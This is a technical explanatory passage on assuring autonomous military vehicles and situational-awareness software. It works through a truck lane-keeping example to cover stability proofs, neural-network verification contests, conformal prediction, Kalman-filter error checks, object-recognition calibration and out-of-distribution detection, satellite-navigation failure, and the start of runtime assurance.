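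Testers can also examine the whole loop from outside, as Gunter and colleagues did with cruise-control software whose code they could not inspect. They can, for example, add delay until the truck begins to weave. With k at 0.5 per second and an existing delay of 0.6 s, the simple equation predicts that the truck will start to oscillate with 0.14 s of added delay and become unstable with 2.54 s. This test needs no equations for the learned components, but its result holds only for the conditions tested. If the truck's object detector takes 0.2 s longer at a crowded junction than on an empty track, the truck may weave at the junction even though it passed the test on the track.

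## What can be proved about behaviour under noise and disturbance?

On a real track, ruts and sensor noise constantly affect a truck, so stability alone does not keep it in its lane. Engineers therefore look for a stronger property, *input-to-state stability*. *Stability and stabilization* describes this informally as the requirement that, whatever the starting state, the state must eventually be small if the inputs are small. The inputs are everything that enters the control loop from outside, including noise and disturbance.

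*Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) gives the formal definition, in which the error at any moment is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting error and fades to zero with time. The second depends only on the largest input so far, and is zero if there is no input. With formulas for both terms, an engineer can calculate a limit on the error from a limit on the noise and disturbance.

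### The truck's error limit

Suppose the truck in the 6 m lane steers back towards the centre line at a speed proportional to its measured offset. Ignoring delay, its true offset x changes at the rate:

x′ = −k(x + n) + d

Here n is the sensor noise, d is the disturbance (the sideways speed that a slope or soft verge gives the truck), and k is the strength of the correction. n never exceeds N and d never exceeds D, in either direction.

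When the truck is to the right of the centre line, x′ is at most −kx + kN + D. This is negative whenever x is greater than N + D/k, so beyond that distance the truck always moves back, however the noise and disturbance combine. The same holds on the left. Solving the equation gives the full limit:

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| e^(−kt) + (N + D/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The starting error fades, leaving an error of at most N + D/k. If k is 0.5 per second, D is 0.3 m/s and N is 0.4 m, the eventual limit is 0.4 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.0 m, well inside the 1.75 m margin. If N is instead 1.2 m, the limit is 1.8 m, which exceeds the margin, so the guarantee fails.

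The limit here is exact, so the failed guarantee means that the truck can leave the lane. Some other limits are stricter than necessary, and failing one of those does not always mean this. If the sensor reads 1.2 m too far to the left while a slope pushes the truck to the right at 0.3 m/s, a truck that starts on the centre line will be 1.75 m off it after about seven seconds. Testers might drive for weeks without meeting both effects at full strength, in the same direction, for that long.

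A designer can restore the guarantee by raising k to 0.6, which lowers the limit to 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 m and leaves 5 cm to spare. But stronger steering reduces only the error caused by the disturbance. No value of k can bring the limit below N, so lowering it further eventually requires a better sensor. With stronger steering, the truck can also tolerate less delay. The eventual limit stays at N + D/k as long as the delay is short enough for the truck to return without oscillating, but longer delays raise it.

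Some stable loops have no such limit. *Stability and stabilization* discusses a system whose error x follows x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the input. With no input, the error dies out from any starting point, but the input has more effect as the error grows. If the error starts at zero, a steady input of 0.4 makes it settle at 0.5, while a steady input of 0.6 makes it grow without limit. Tests that used only small inputs would not reveal this. Adding a correction that grows faster than the amplified input, such as a −x³ term, keeps the error bounded.

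### Reachable and invariant sets

Real vehicles have too many interacting quantities for a formula as short as N + D/k. Engineers instead compute the *reachable set*, which is every state the system could enter within a given time, from a given range of starting points, under any permitted noise and disturbance. The simple truck's reachable set is easy to find by hand. With N at 0.4 m, a truck that starts within 0.5 m of the centre line will be within 0.82 m of it after two seconds, within 0.96 m after five, and never more than 1.0 m away. This one calculation covers every permitted starting point and sequence of errors, whereas each simulation run covers only one of each.

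An *invariant set* is a set of states that a system never leaves after entering it. Engineers can check one by examining only its edge. At 1.75 m to the right of the centre line, even with the worst permitted errors, the truck moves back at 0.5 × (1.75 − 0.4) − 0.3 = 0.375 m/s. The same is true at the left edge, so a truck that starts in the lane never leaves it. If N were 1.2 m, the truck could still be moving outwards at 0.025 m/s at the edge, so the lane would not be invariant. Engineers often use Lyapunov functions to find invariant sets. If such a function is falling everywhere on the edge of the region where its value is at or below a fixed level, the system cannot leave that region.

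For more complicated machines, the computer has to enclose the true set in a shape that it can store. It may use a box, or a *zonotope*, a symmetrical flat-sided shape that the computer stores as a centre and a list of line segments. For a vehicle with a neural network as its controller, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Enclose all the starting states.
2. Enclose every command that the network could give in those states.
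3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the vehicle could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

Each enclosure may be too large but never too small, which engineers call *over-approximation*. If the enclosures stay within the lane, so does the modelled truck. If any enclosure extends past the edge, the result is inconclusive, because the truck may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too large.

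The excess can build up quickly. In a weaving truck, sideways offset turns into sideways speed and back again, so with suitable units its state moves round a circle. Suppose the possible states fill a square, which turns by an eighth of a circle at each step. The smallest upright square that contains the turned one is 1.41 times as wide. If the computer encloses the set this way ten times, its final square is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set has not grown. Zonotopes avoid this problem because they can turn with the states, but they fit curved shapes poorly.

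Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four such programs on 12 problems with neural-network controllers. In one problem, which resembles a convoy, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons follows another car that suddenly brakes. Each of the four programs took about three seconds or less to prove that the follower keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

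None of the programs tested on a spacecraft-docking problem could initially prove that the craft would obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states that one program calculated the craft could reach grew uncontrollably within 40 seconds. Another program found a proof only after the researchers halved the range of starting speeds.

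Proofs also become harder as the number of quantities in the state grows. When an enclosure is too loose, the usual remedy is to split the starting set and treat each part separately, but cutting each of 12 quantities into ten slices produces a trillion parts. The competition includes a small drone with 12 quantities in its state, six of which vary at the start. The task is to prove that the drone climbs to a set height and stays there. One program did this in 33 seconds. A second split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth as wide.

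Designers can also make a controller easier to verify by training it on whole sets of possible inputs instead of single points. The competition included two controllers that steer a robot round an obstacle, one trained each way. One program took two seconds to verify the controller trained on sets and 412 seconds to verify the other.

These controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and each receives a short list of numbers such as speed and distance. A truck that drives by camera has to get those numbers from an image first.

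### Verifying a neural network

A *verifier* is a program that takes a neural network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a *counterexample*, an input in the set for which the condition fails.

For example, suppose a network has two ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.2 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the separate bounds gives a sum of at most 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. Together,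 the two cases cover every allowed input and prove that the sum stays below 1.2.

Every unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Twenty such units give about a million cases, and 300 give more cases than there are atoms in the universe. Good verifiers avoid splitting into most of these cases by calculating tighter limits, but Sasaki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

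Researchers in neural network verification hold an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

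This figure needs some caution because almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence-classifying networks with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). Without those problems, the winner's share is 91%. The winner's developers also proposed six of the 24 sets and helped with a seventh, although the organisers ran all the programs. The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets most closely related to vehicles and cameras.

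| What the verifier had to prove | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small drone's controller is stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| A control system stays in a safe set from any state inside it | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions obeys set rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A taxiing aircraft's steering stays close to a simple formula | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
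| An indoor object keeps its label when the camera moves slightly | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| A traffic sign keeps its label when pixels change slightly | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| A photograph keeps its label when pixels change slightly | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that network size is not the only obstacle to proof. The winner settled every problem on a network with 138 million parameters, but no program proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Many of the sign problems allow larger changes, and in most cases the property was false.

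Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for the program in fourth place. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, and only a false proof would make an unsafe truck look safe. One set of problems includes hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, but the other sets can't catch them reliably. On a set of small image networks, one program reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner proved 123. The set's proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the contest offers little evidence on whether the 77 additional proofs are sound. The organisers eventually want each verifier to produce a proof that can be checked.

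### How far this is from a truck's camera

One set of problems uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a well-known program that finds objects in images. The winner proved 66 of the 72 problems in this set. The cut-down version takes images 52 pixels square, while the original normally takes images 416 pixels square, which have 64 times as many pixels. The developers also replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

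The proofs also cover only small changes. In the set of indoor objects, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A truck on a rough track shakes its camera much more, and a splash of mud can change thousands of pixels completely. Verifiable networks may also be less accurate. One network trained for easier verification classifies 57% of test images correctly, and the verifier could confirm for only 35% of test images that small changes would not alter the answer.

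Most proofs about images show that a network gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of one chosen picture, such as a photo of a road sign. They cannot show that it will recognise every person who might step in front of a truck, because nobody can write a formula that separates all images of people from all other images.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by replacing the camera with a second neural network that generates images. The taxiing aircraft example in the table uses this method. Its combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can cover the whole range of these numbers much more easily than all possible images. Nine programs in the contest settled all 60 problems. A proof applies to a real aircraft only if the generated images are close enough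 to what its camera records.

Another option is to leave the perception network unproved and treat its mistakes as sensor noise. If its position estimate is never wrong by more than N, the formula for the truck limits the offset, whatever happens inside the network. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a similar arrangement. A camera on an uncrewed aircraft's wing records the runway, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a simple controller steers. The paper compares two networks, one slightly biased on one side of the line and the other making large errors far out on the opposite side. Both worked satisfactorily in simulated runs down the runway because the controller could tolerate their errors.

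For a perception network, engineers still have to estimate N from data because nobody can prove a value that covers every scene.

### Noise without a hard limit

*Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) applies the ordinary definition of input-to-state stability to disturbances that come from a bounded distribution. Many sensors have no clear bound on their error. Engineers often model their noise as Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in which large errors are rare but no size of error is impossible. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the error, is 0.2 m, about 4.6% of readings are wrong by more than 0.4 m. At ten readings a second, errors would break the assumption behind the truck's 1.0 m limit about once every two seconds.

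A single reading that is wrong by 1 m for a tenth of a second moves the truck by only 5 cm. How long the errors last matters more. If the errors in different readings are independent, they largely cancel out and typically move the truck by about 3 cm. If the error drifts slowly over several minutes, the truck follows it and is typically moved by close to the full 20 cm. Two sensors with the same standard deviation on their data sheets can therefore affect the truck very differently.

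Engineers can still prove a limit that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a 10 km trip takes 1,000 seconds and involves 10,000 readings, and the army accepts a failure on 1 trip in 1,000. The engineer chooses N so that the error in each reading has a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding it. The chances for all the readings then add up to at most 1 in 1,000, whether or not the errors are related. For this noise, N is about 1.07 m. Adding 0.6 m for the disturbance gives a limit of 1.67 m, so the truck stays in its lane for the whole trip with a probability of at least 99.9%.

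The weak point is the figure of 1 in 10 million, because testers would have to record readings for about 280 hours to expect one error that large. In practice, the engineer assumes that the bell curve still holds for errors much larger than those recorded. Real sensors often produce more large errors than the curve predicts, for example when a satellite signal bounces off a cliff.

### Conformal prediction

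*Conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose testers drive 99 trips with accurate survey equipment aboard and record the largest position error on each trip as *calibration* data, and the largest of these 99 errors is 0.9 m. If the next trip is like the others, each of the 100 trips is equally likely to contain the largest error, so there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the next trip's error exceeds 0.9 m. The truck's offset will then stay within 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 m with a probability of at least 99%, provided that the disturbance does not exceed its limit.

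The method requires no knowledge of how the perception network works, so it can be used with networks that are too large to verify. Two programs in the 2026 contest include it. One program's developers say it scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. High probabilities also require a lot of data, and a claim of 99.9% would need at least 999 trips.

The 1 in 100 is an average over the sets of 99 trips the testers might have driven. If the trips are independent, about one set in 20 would leave the true risk above 3%. The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so it can hold even if all the failures happen in dust.

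The most important assumption is that the new trip resembles the calibration trips. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, and it means that shuffling the order of the trips would not change the probabilities. The example counts whole trips because successive video frames are nearly copies of each other and so are not exchangeable. A move from dry gravel to wet jungle breaks the assumption, as does an opponent who waits for the conditions in which the truck performs worst.

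The truck's own driving can break it too. If a skilled driver steers during calibration, the camera records few views from near the edge of the lane, where an autonomous truck may end up. In one hand-made set of training images, He and Schumann found a similar gap: the set covered normal journeys down the runway but not an aircraft that joins the runway halfway along.

### What a proof rules out

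A common objection to such proofs is that they apply to a model of the machine rather than the machine itself. Sasaki and colleagues report an example in which a neural network has to swing a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three programs modelled the network as issuing a new command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth modelled the command as changing continuously and found that the network fails. Each result is correct for its own model, so if a truck's designers change how often its computer updates the steering, they need a new proof.

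Computers also round numbers, and different computers round them differently. The organisers of the 2026 contest had to create a separate category for counterexamples that were valid only to within 0.0001. In metres, that is a tenth of a millimetre, which makes no difference to a truck's position in its lane, but a rounding error could change a network's output from "person" to "no person" when the two scores are almost equal.

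Designers of complex systems cannot fully verify many safety requirements in advance, according to He and Schumann. The Department of Defense lists formal verification as one test method among several.

Even so, the proof shows that no permitted combination of noise, disturbance and starting position takes the modelled truck out of its lane, which tests can't show because they can't try every combination. If a real truck leaves its lane, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have been false, so engineers can check the assumptions about sensor error, the sideways push, the starting position and the truck's response to steering.

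Engineers can also account for the model's inaccuracy in the proof by treating it as extra disturbance. With N at 0.4 m, the truck at the edge of its lane still moves inwards at 0.375 m/s or more. The proof therefore holds as long as the real truck's sideways speed differs from the model's by less than 0.375 m/s. Testers can measure this difference.

The simple equation would probably fail this test. A truck driving at 10 m/s has to turn by about six degrees to move sideways at 1 m/s, and until it has turned, its sideways speed may differ from the equation's by much more than 0.375 m/s. The engineers would have to add the heading to the model and compute a new reachable set. Testers could then drive the truck on gravel, wet grass and wet clay and compare its path with the new model's predictions. If the difference on wet clay were larger than the new proof allows, the proof would not cover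 that surface, and the army would have to keep the truck off it or find other evidence that it is safe there.

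## How do situational-awareness systems detect errors in their own picture?

The limits calculated so far for the truck depend on knowing how wrong its sensors can be. This knowledge matters even more for a program that only draws a map, because it gets no physical sign of a mistake, such as running off the road. Such a program can detect errors only by comparing reports with each other and with its own predictions.

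### Predict, compare, correct

Suppose a program tracks a supply vehicle along a straight road from one radar report per second. The usual method is a *Kalman filter*, which repeats three steps:

1. **Predict.** From the vehicle's last position and speed, the filter predicts that it is now at the 100 m mark. The vehicle may have sped up or slowed down, so the prediction has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 3 m².
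2. **Compare.** The radar, whose own error has a variance of 1 m², puts the vehicle at 102 m. Engineers call the 2 m difference the *innovation*.
3. **Correct.** The filter moves its estimate by 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the difference, to 101.5 m. The variance falls to 0.75 m², lower than that of the prediction or the radar alone.

Over the next second, the vehicle's uncertain movement raises the variance to 3 m² again, and the cycle repeats. With a less precise radar (variance 9 m²), the filter would move its estimate by only 25% of the difference.

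If the filter's figures are right, the innovation has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4 m² and a standard deviation of 2 m. The *innovation test* divides the squared innovation by this variance. An innovation of 2 m scores 1, which is normal, while one of 6 m scores 36 / 4 = 9. If nothing is wrong and the noise follows a bell curve, only 5% of scores exceed 3.84, so a filter using that 95% threshold would reject the report with the 6 m innovation.

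That threshold also rejects a good report about every 20 seconds. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) gives 99.7% as an example of a stricter level, which raises the threshold to about 8.8. The 6 m difference would still fail, but a 5 m difference, which scores 6.25, would pass.

The test can run in the field because it doesn't require the vehicle's true position. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that checking the estimate itself does require the true position, so engineers can do that only in simulation or with separate reference equipment. But the innovation test relies on the filter's own figures. If an engineer has set the standard deviation at 4 m instead of 2 m, the 6 m difference scores only 2.25 and passes.

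A failed test also doesn't show whether the radar report or the prediction is wrong. If the vehicle has turned into a side road, the report is right, but a filter that rejects every surprising report will keep plotting the vehicle along the road it has left. Designers can guard against this by counting consecutive rejections. Three in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 sets of three independent readings, so they probably mean that the prediction needs resetting.

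A subtler mistake is to check the filter's health using only the scores of accepted reports. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that these scores are too low on average, because the filter has already discarded the large ones. In the radar example, the average score should be 1, but the average of the accepted scores is about 0.76. An engineer or an automatic tuning program might therefore treat the radar as more accurate than its specification and lower the assumed noise, which would make the filter reject more good reports. The bias is worse when several reports could belong to the same vehicle and the filter picks the nearest one.

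### Errors that grow slowly

The filter builds each prediction from earlier reports, so the innovation test detects sudden jumps much better than slow drift. Suppose the radar's mounting twists as it warms up, and the error in its reports grows by 0.1 m every second. The filter's estimate follows the reports, closing 75% of the gap each time, so the drift adds only 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.13 m to each innovation, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 2 m. After ten minutes the plotted position is 60 m wrong, and the test has rejected hardly more reports than it would have without the drift.

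Engineers can look for drift by testing many readings together. *IM-GIV* (2024), a scheme that combines satellite, inertial and camera data, tests each sensor's discrepancies over a sliding window of recent readings. For the radar, an engineer could average the innovations, since drift pushes them all the same way. But an average of 0.13 m can be distinguished from noise only after about 860 readings, which take more than 14 minutes, and by then the error has reached 86 m.

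A second radar on a different mounting would help much more. If it is equally accurate, the difference between the two radars' reports has a standard deviation of 1.4 m, and a gap of 2.8 m fails the test. The drift reaches 2.8 m in 28 seconds. This works only if the two radars' errors are independent.

### Counting one report twice

Programs that merge reports often wrongly assume that the reports are independent. Suppose two headquarters each send the position of a parked vehicle, with a variance of 4 m². If the reports are independent, combining them gives a variance of 1 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2 m². If both headquarters are repeating the same drone's report, the second report adds no information, and the true variance is still 4 m².

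The error grows with each copy. After ten copies of one report, the program would calculate a variance of 0.4 m², when the true variance is still 4 m². Suppose a second drone then makes an independent observation, also with a variance of 4 m², that puts the vehicle 5 m from the program's estimate. The difference should have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 m², so the new report should score 25 / 8 = 3.1 and pass. Using 0.4 m², the program calculates a score of 25 / 4.4 = 5.7 and rejects the report, even though it is the only new evidence since the first report.

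*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a paper on drones that track objects at sea, lists several causes of such hidden links. The drones may relay each other's reports, share starting information, observe the same things, or use the same model of how objects move. If each report records which sensor made the observation and when, a program can discard exact repeats. Discarding repeats doesn't help when two drones make separate observations but take their own positions from the same faulty map.

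A cautious remedy is *covariance intersection*, which combines two variances P₁ and P₂ as follows:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

The weight w can take any value from 0 to 1. When both variances are 4 m², the combined variance is also 4 m² for any w, so the program gains no precision from a report that may be a copy. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case with variances of 1.

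Covariance intersection is still useful when two sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose one drone locates a vehicle well along the road (variance 1 m²) but poorly across it (16 m²), and another drone does the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of about 1.9 m² in both directions. Treating the drones' errors as independent would give a lower variance, 0.94 m², but that figure is overconfident if the errors aren't independent.

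According to *State Estimation* (2026), the combined result is consistent for any weight, meaning it doesn't understate the uncertainty, but it is pessimistic because the method treats all sources as fully correlated. The guarantee also requires each source to report its own variance correctly. If both drones are 50 m wrong and report a variance of 4 m², the combined position will be just as wrong.

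### How confident should a recogniser be?

A map also has to show what each object is. Most programs use a neural network to give each detected object a label and a confidence score. The scores are *calibrated* if the network is right about eight times in ten when its confidence is 0.8.

Calibration is hard to achieve for the small objects in drone images. Zhang and Su (2026) studied it in *Correctness Metric Matters*, using HIT-UAV, a set of infrared images taken by drones flying at 60 to 130 m. A person fills 0.09% of the picture on average. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training when its confidence doesn't match its correctness, but on HIT-UAV this made calibration worse. Among the images where people stood out least from the background, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076.

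This happened because the penalty treated a detection as correct only if the network's box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall, a box two pixels too far to the side and one pixel too high overlaps by only 30%. Training therefore lowered the network's confidence in a detection accurate enough for a search party to use. A measure based on the distance between the boxes scores the same detection 0.87 out of 1. Training with this measure improved calibration compared with the standard penalty and hardly changed detection accuracy. Zhang and Su judged calibration partly by the new measure itself, which favours their method, but a separate check based on the distance between box centres also showed better calibration.

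Even good calibration holds only on average, for objects like those in the test set. It gives no assurance about a type of vehicle that was absent from the training data.

### Objects the network has never seen

*Out-of-distribution detection* tries to flag inputs that differ from the training data. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compared several methods on everyday photographs and street scenes. They set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of known objects, then counted how many unknown objects it also accepted. The table compares the network's own confidence with their new method, which measures how far an object's internal features are from those of known objects.

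| Known objects | Source of unknown objects | Missed using confidence | Missed using new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | MS-COCO | 72% | 44% |
| Everyday photographs | OpenImages | 75% | 29% |
| Street scenes | MS-COCO | 81% | 24% |
| Street scenes | OpenImages | 79% | 14% |

The network labelled one giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The new method flagged the giraffe but missed a zebra that looked like a horse.

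The false-alarm rate also depends on how large the object appears in the picture and whether the edge of the picture cuts it off. When Lee and colleagues used a single threshold for all street objects, the rate varied with these factors from 0% to 37%. Comparing each object only with others of similar size and position kept the rate between about 3% and 6%. A drone that changes height would need this correction, because the same truck looks smaller from higher up.

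Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a burden when unfamiliar objects are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 detected objects are unfamiliar, a system that matched the best result in the table would correctly flag about nine of them and wrongly flag about 50 familiar ones. An analyst who finds that most flags are false may stop checking them.

These figures leave out unknown objects that the network doesn't detect at all. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), another benchmark, counts overlooked objects as well as mislabelled ones. On a route map, an overlooked obstacle is probably worse than a mislabelled one, because the planner treats the road as clear.

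Tests on street photographs are also a poor predictor of how detectors perform on military sensors. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle, with added noise. They set a threshold that flagged about 1% of such images as unfamiliar. When they tested four of the networks on 1,345 real radar images of the same ten types, the detector flagged 16% to 32% as unfamiliar. The networks still misidentified 8% to 24% of the images it passed as familiar.

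The detector flagged 432 images for the most accurate of the four networks, but the network had identified 336 of them correctly. Discarding the flagged images would have removed those 336 correct answers along with 96 mistakes, and left another 76 mistakes in place. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good substitute for measuring whether a network can do its task. This result covers one detection method, though they report a similar outcome with another.

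*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) found that a network's confidence is unreliable for rejecting unknown military vehicles. It also reports that a good score against one set of unknown vehicles may not carry over to another set.

### Gaps in the reference library

A network can also misidentify familiar vehicles if it has never seen them from the current angle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The training data covered 30 types at both a shallow and a steep viewing angle, 45° apart, and the other ten types at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, the network identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time but the other ten only 9% of the time. It mistook the vehicle for one of the 30 types in 89.5% of the images of those ten.

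When the training data had no steep images of any type, accuracy at that angle was 22%. Adding steep images of 30 types therefore made recognition of the missing types worse. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the look of the steep angle as a sign of those 30 types. The network had no "unknown" option, so when it failed to recognise a type, it gave a wrong name. An operator who checked it on the 30 well-covered types would have had little reason to suspect a gap.

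The same preprint shows that networks can rely on the background. In a well-known set of radar images of ten military vehicles, a network still identified 73% of the vehicles correctly after Shaya blanked out the centre of each image, including the vehicle. For the civilian vehicles, accuracy fell from 97% in the training scenes to 23% in new ones, and rose to 31% when the images showed only the vehicle.

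Shaya proposes that the system compare its known viewing angle with the angles in the library for each type of vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't depend on the network detecting that an image is unfamiliar. The same approach would work for other conditions that the system can measure, such as altitude or light level. The angle check wouldn't detect a new type of vehicle photographed from a familiar angle.

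Some newer detectors search for whatever a user describes in words, instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) points out that developers train them mainly on ground-level pictures, whereas drones often photograph small, crowded objects from directly above.

### When satellite positions fail

A drone that misjudges its own position by 100 m will misplace everything it reports by a similar distance. Positioning problems have become common near wars. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, aircraft and ship crews around the Baltic and Black Seas have often reported lost or false satellite positions.

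A satellite-navigation receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. A fifth lets it check whether all the signals fit one position, and a sixth can help it identify a faulty signal. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) describes how aircraft use such checks to warn crews when the position error may exceed a tolerable limit. Newer versions combine several countries' satellites and can handle more than one fault at once, but need more computing. The usual versions assume that ordinary errors follow a bell curve, although errors in real satellite signals often don't.

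The checks detect disagreement among signals, so they can miss an error that all the signals share. The platform therefore also needs evidence from non-satellite sources, such as wheel turns, landmarks or an *inertial sensor*, which measures acceleration and rotation.

These sources can replace satellites for a while. An inertial sensor tracks position by adding up accelerations, so a small constant error in its readings produces a growing error in position. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position out by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m after one minute and 1,800 m after ten. A truck that measures distance by counting wheel turns, with a 2% error, would be 120 m out after ten minutes at 10 m/s. A camera can remove most of the accumulated error by matching a landmark to the map, provided the match is correct.

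Actual drift depends on the instrument, the terrain and how the vehicle is driven, so testers have to measure it in the conditions where the system will be used. The software can then widen the stated uncertainty at the measured rate. If a drone has had no satellite signal for ten minutes and no landmarks to correct its position, but still reports that position to within 3 m, people reading the map should not believe the figure.

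### Limits for a system that only reports

A truck's behaviour is bounded if it stays in its lane, but for a mapping program the limit has to apply to the error in what it reports, and the program has to disclose how large that error may be. A requirement might read: "In clear weather, at least 95% of plotted vehicles shall lie within the circle drawn around them, and no circle shall have a radius above 20 m unless the map marks the position as doubtful."

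Both parts are necessary, because a program could meet the first alone by drawing circles 50 km wide and the second alone by drawing small circles in the wrong places.

A program that counts the same position report more than once draws its error circle too small. With a variance of 4 m² in each direction, a 95% circle has a radius of 4.9 m. If the program counts the report twice, it draws a radius of 3.5 m, and the circle contains the vehicle only 78% of the time. If it counts the report ten times, the radius shrinks to 1.5 m and the circle contains the vehicle only 26% of the time. Testers can find this fault by placing vehicles at surveyed positions and counting how many lie inside their circles.

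The age of each item also matters. Even aboard one aircraft, parts of the picture update at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that detects objects about 30 times a second but updates its three-dimensional map only about twice a second. On a headquarters map, some items may be minutes old. A vehicle last seen a minute ago at 10 m/s could now be 600 m away, so the circle showing where it might be has to grow until a new report arrives.

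A program can disclose uncertainty about a label if it is allowed to report an "unidentified vehicle". This is less useful than a correct name, but the planner still learns that a vehicle is there and that somebody should look again.

### When people rely on a false picture

In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel describes a hypothetical case in which false or poor data lead a reconnaissance drone to report that an area probably contains few civilians. Soldiers who act on the report wouldn't necessarily know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving situation they might have no time to check. The article also notes that soldiers can watch for a fault found in testing, such as a camera that confuses trees with people, but have no reason to look for one that never appeared there.

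Confidence scores can make this worse. Suppose an analyst has time to check 20 of the 100 objects on a map and picks the 20 with the lowest confidence. This is sensible if the scores are calibrated, but an unfamiliar vehicle mislabelled with a confidence of 0.96, like the giraffe, will probably not be among the 20. The analyst would do better to spend some of the time checking random objects and some checking those whose mislabelling would do the most harm.

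People can double count too. An officer who reads in a drone's report that a bridge is intact, then sees it marked intact on the headquarters map, may take the map as confirmation even though the marking came from the same report. If the map displays the original source and time of each item, the officer can notice that both came from one report.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test, meaning that operators rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Testers could measure this by planting errors in a picture and counting how many the operators challenge, along with how many correct items they reject. The first release leaves the testing of generative AI, including programs that summarize reports, to later editions.

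Operators can't verify everything, so commanders have to decide which items need a second, independent source. For example, if the only evidence that a bridge is intact comes from one drone, checking it with a different kind of sensor before ten loaded trucks cross is probably worth a delay of several minutes.

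## How does runtime assurance keep a system within its limits?

An officer may have time to check a report about a bridge before a convoy crosses, but nobody can check every command a moving truck's software issues. Runtime assurance therefore uses a monitor to check the commands and a *fallback controller*, a simple, thoroughly verified function, to take over when necessary. Engineers can then use driving software that is too complicated to verify, because the truck's safety no longer depends on it alone.

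### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace runtime assurance to the *Simplex architecture*, which control engineers proposed in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade a running control system. If the new controller misbehaved, a trusted one took over. In 2001 Lui Sha, one of those engineers, summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called the approach "run time assurance" in 2013.

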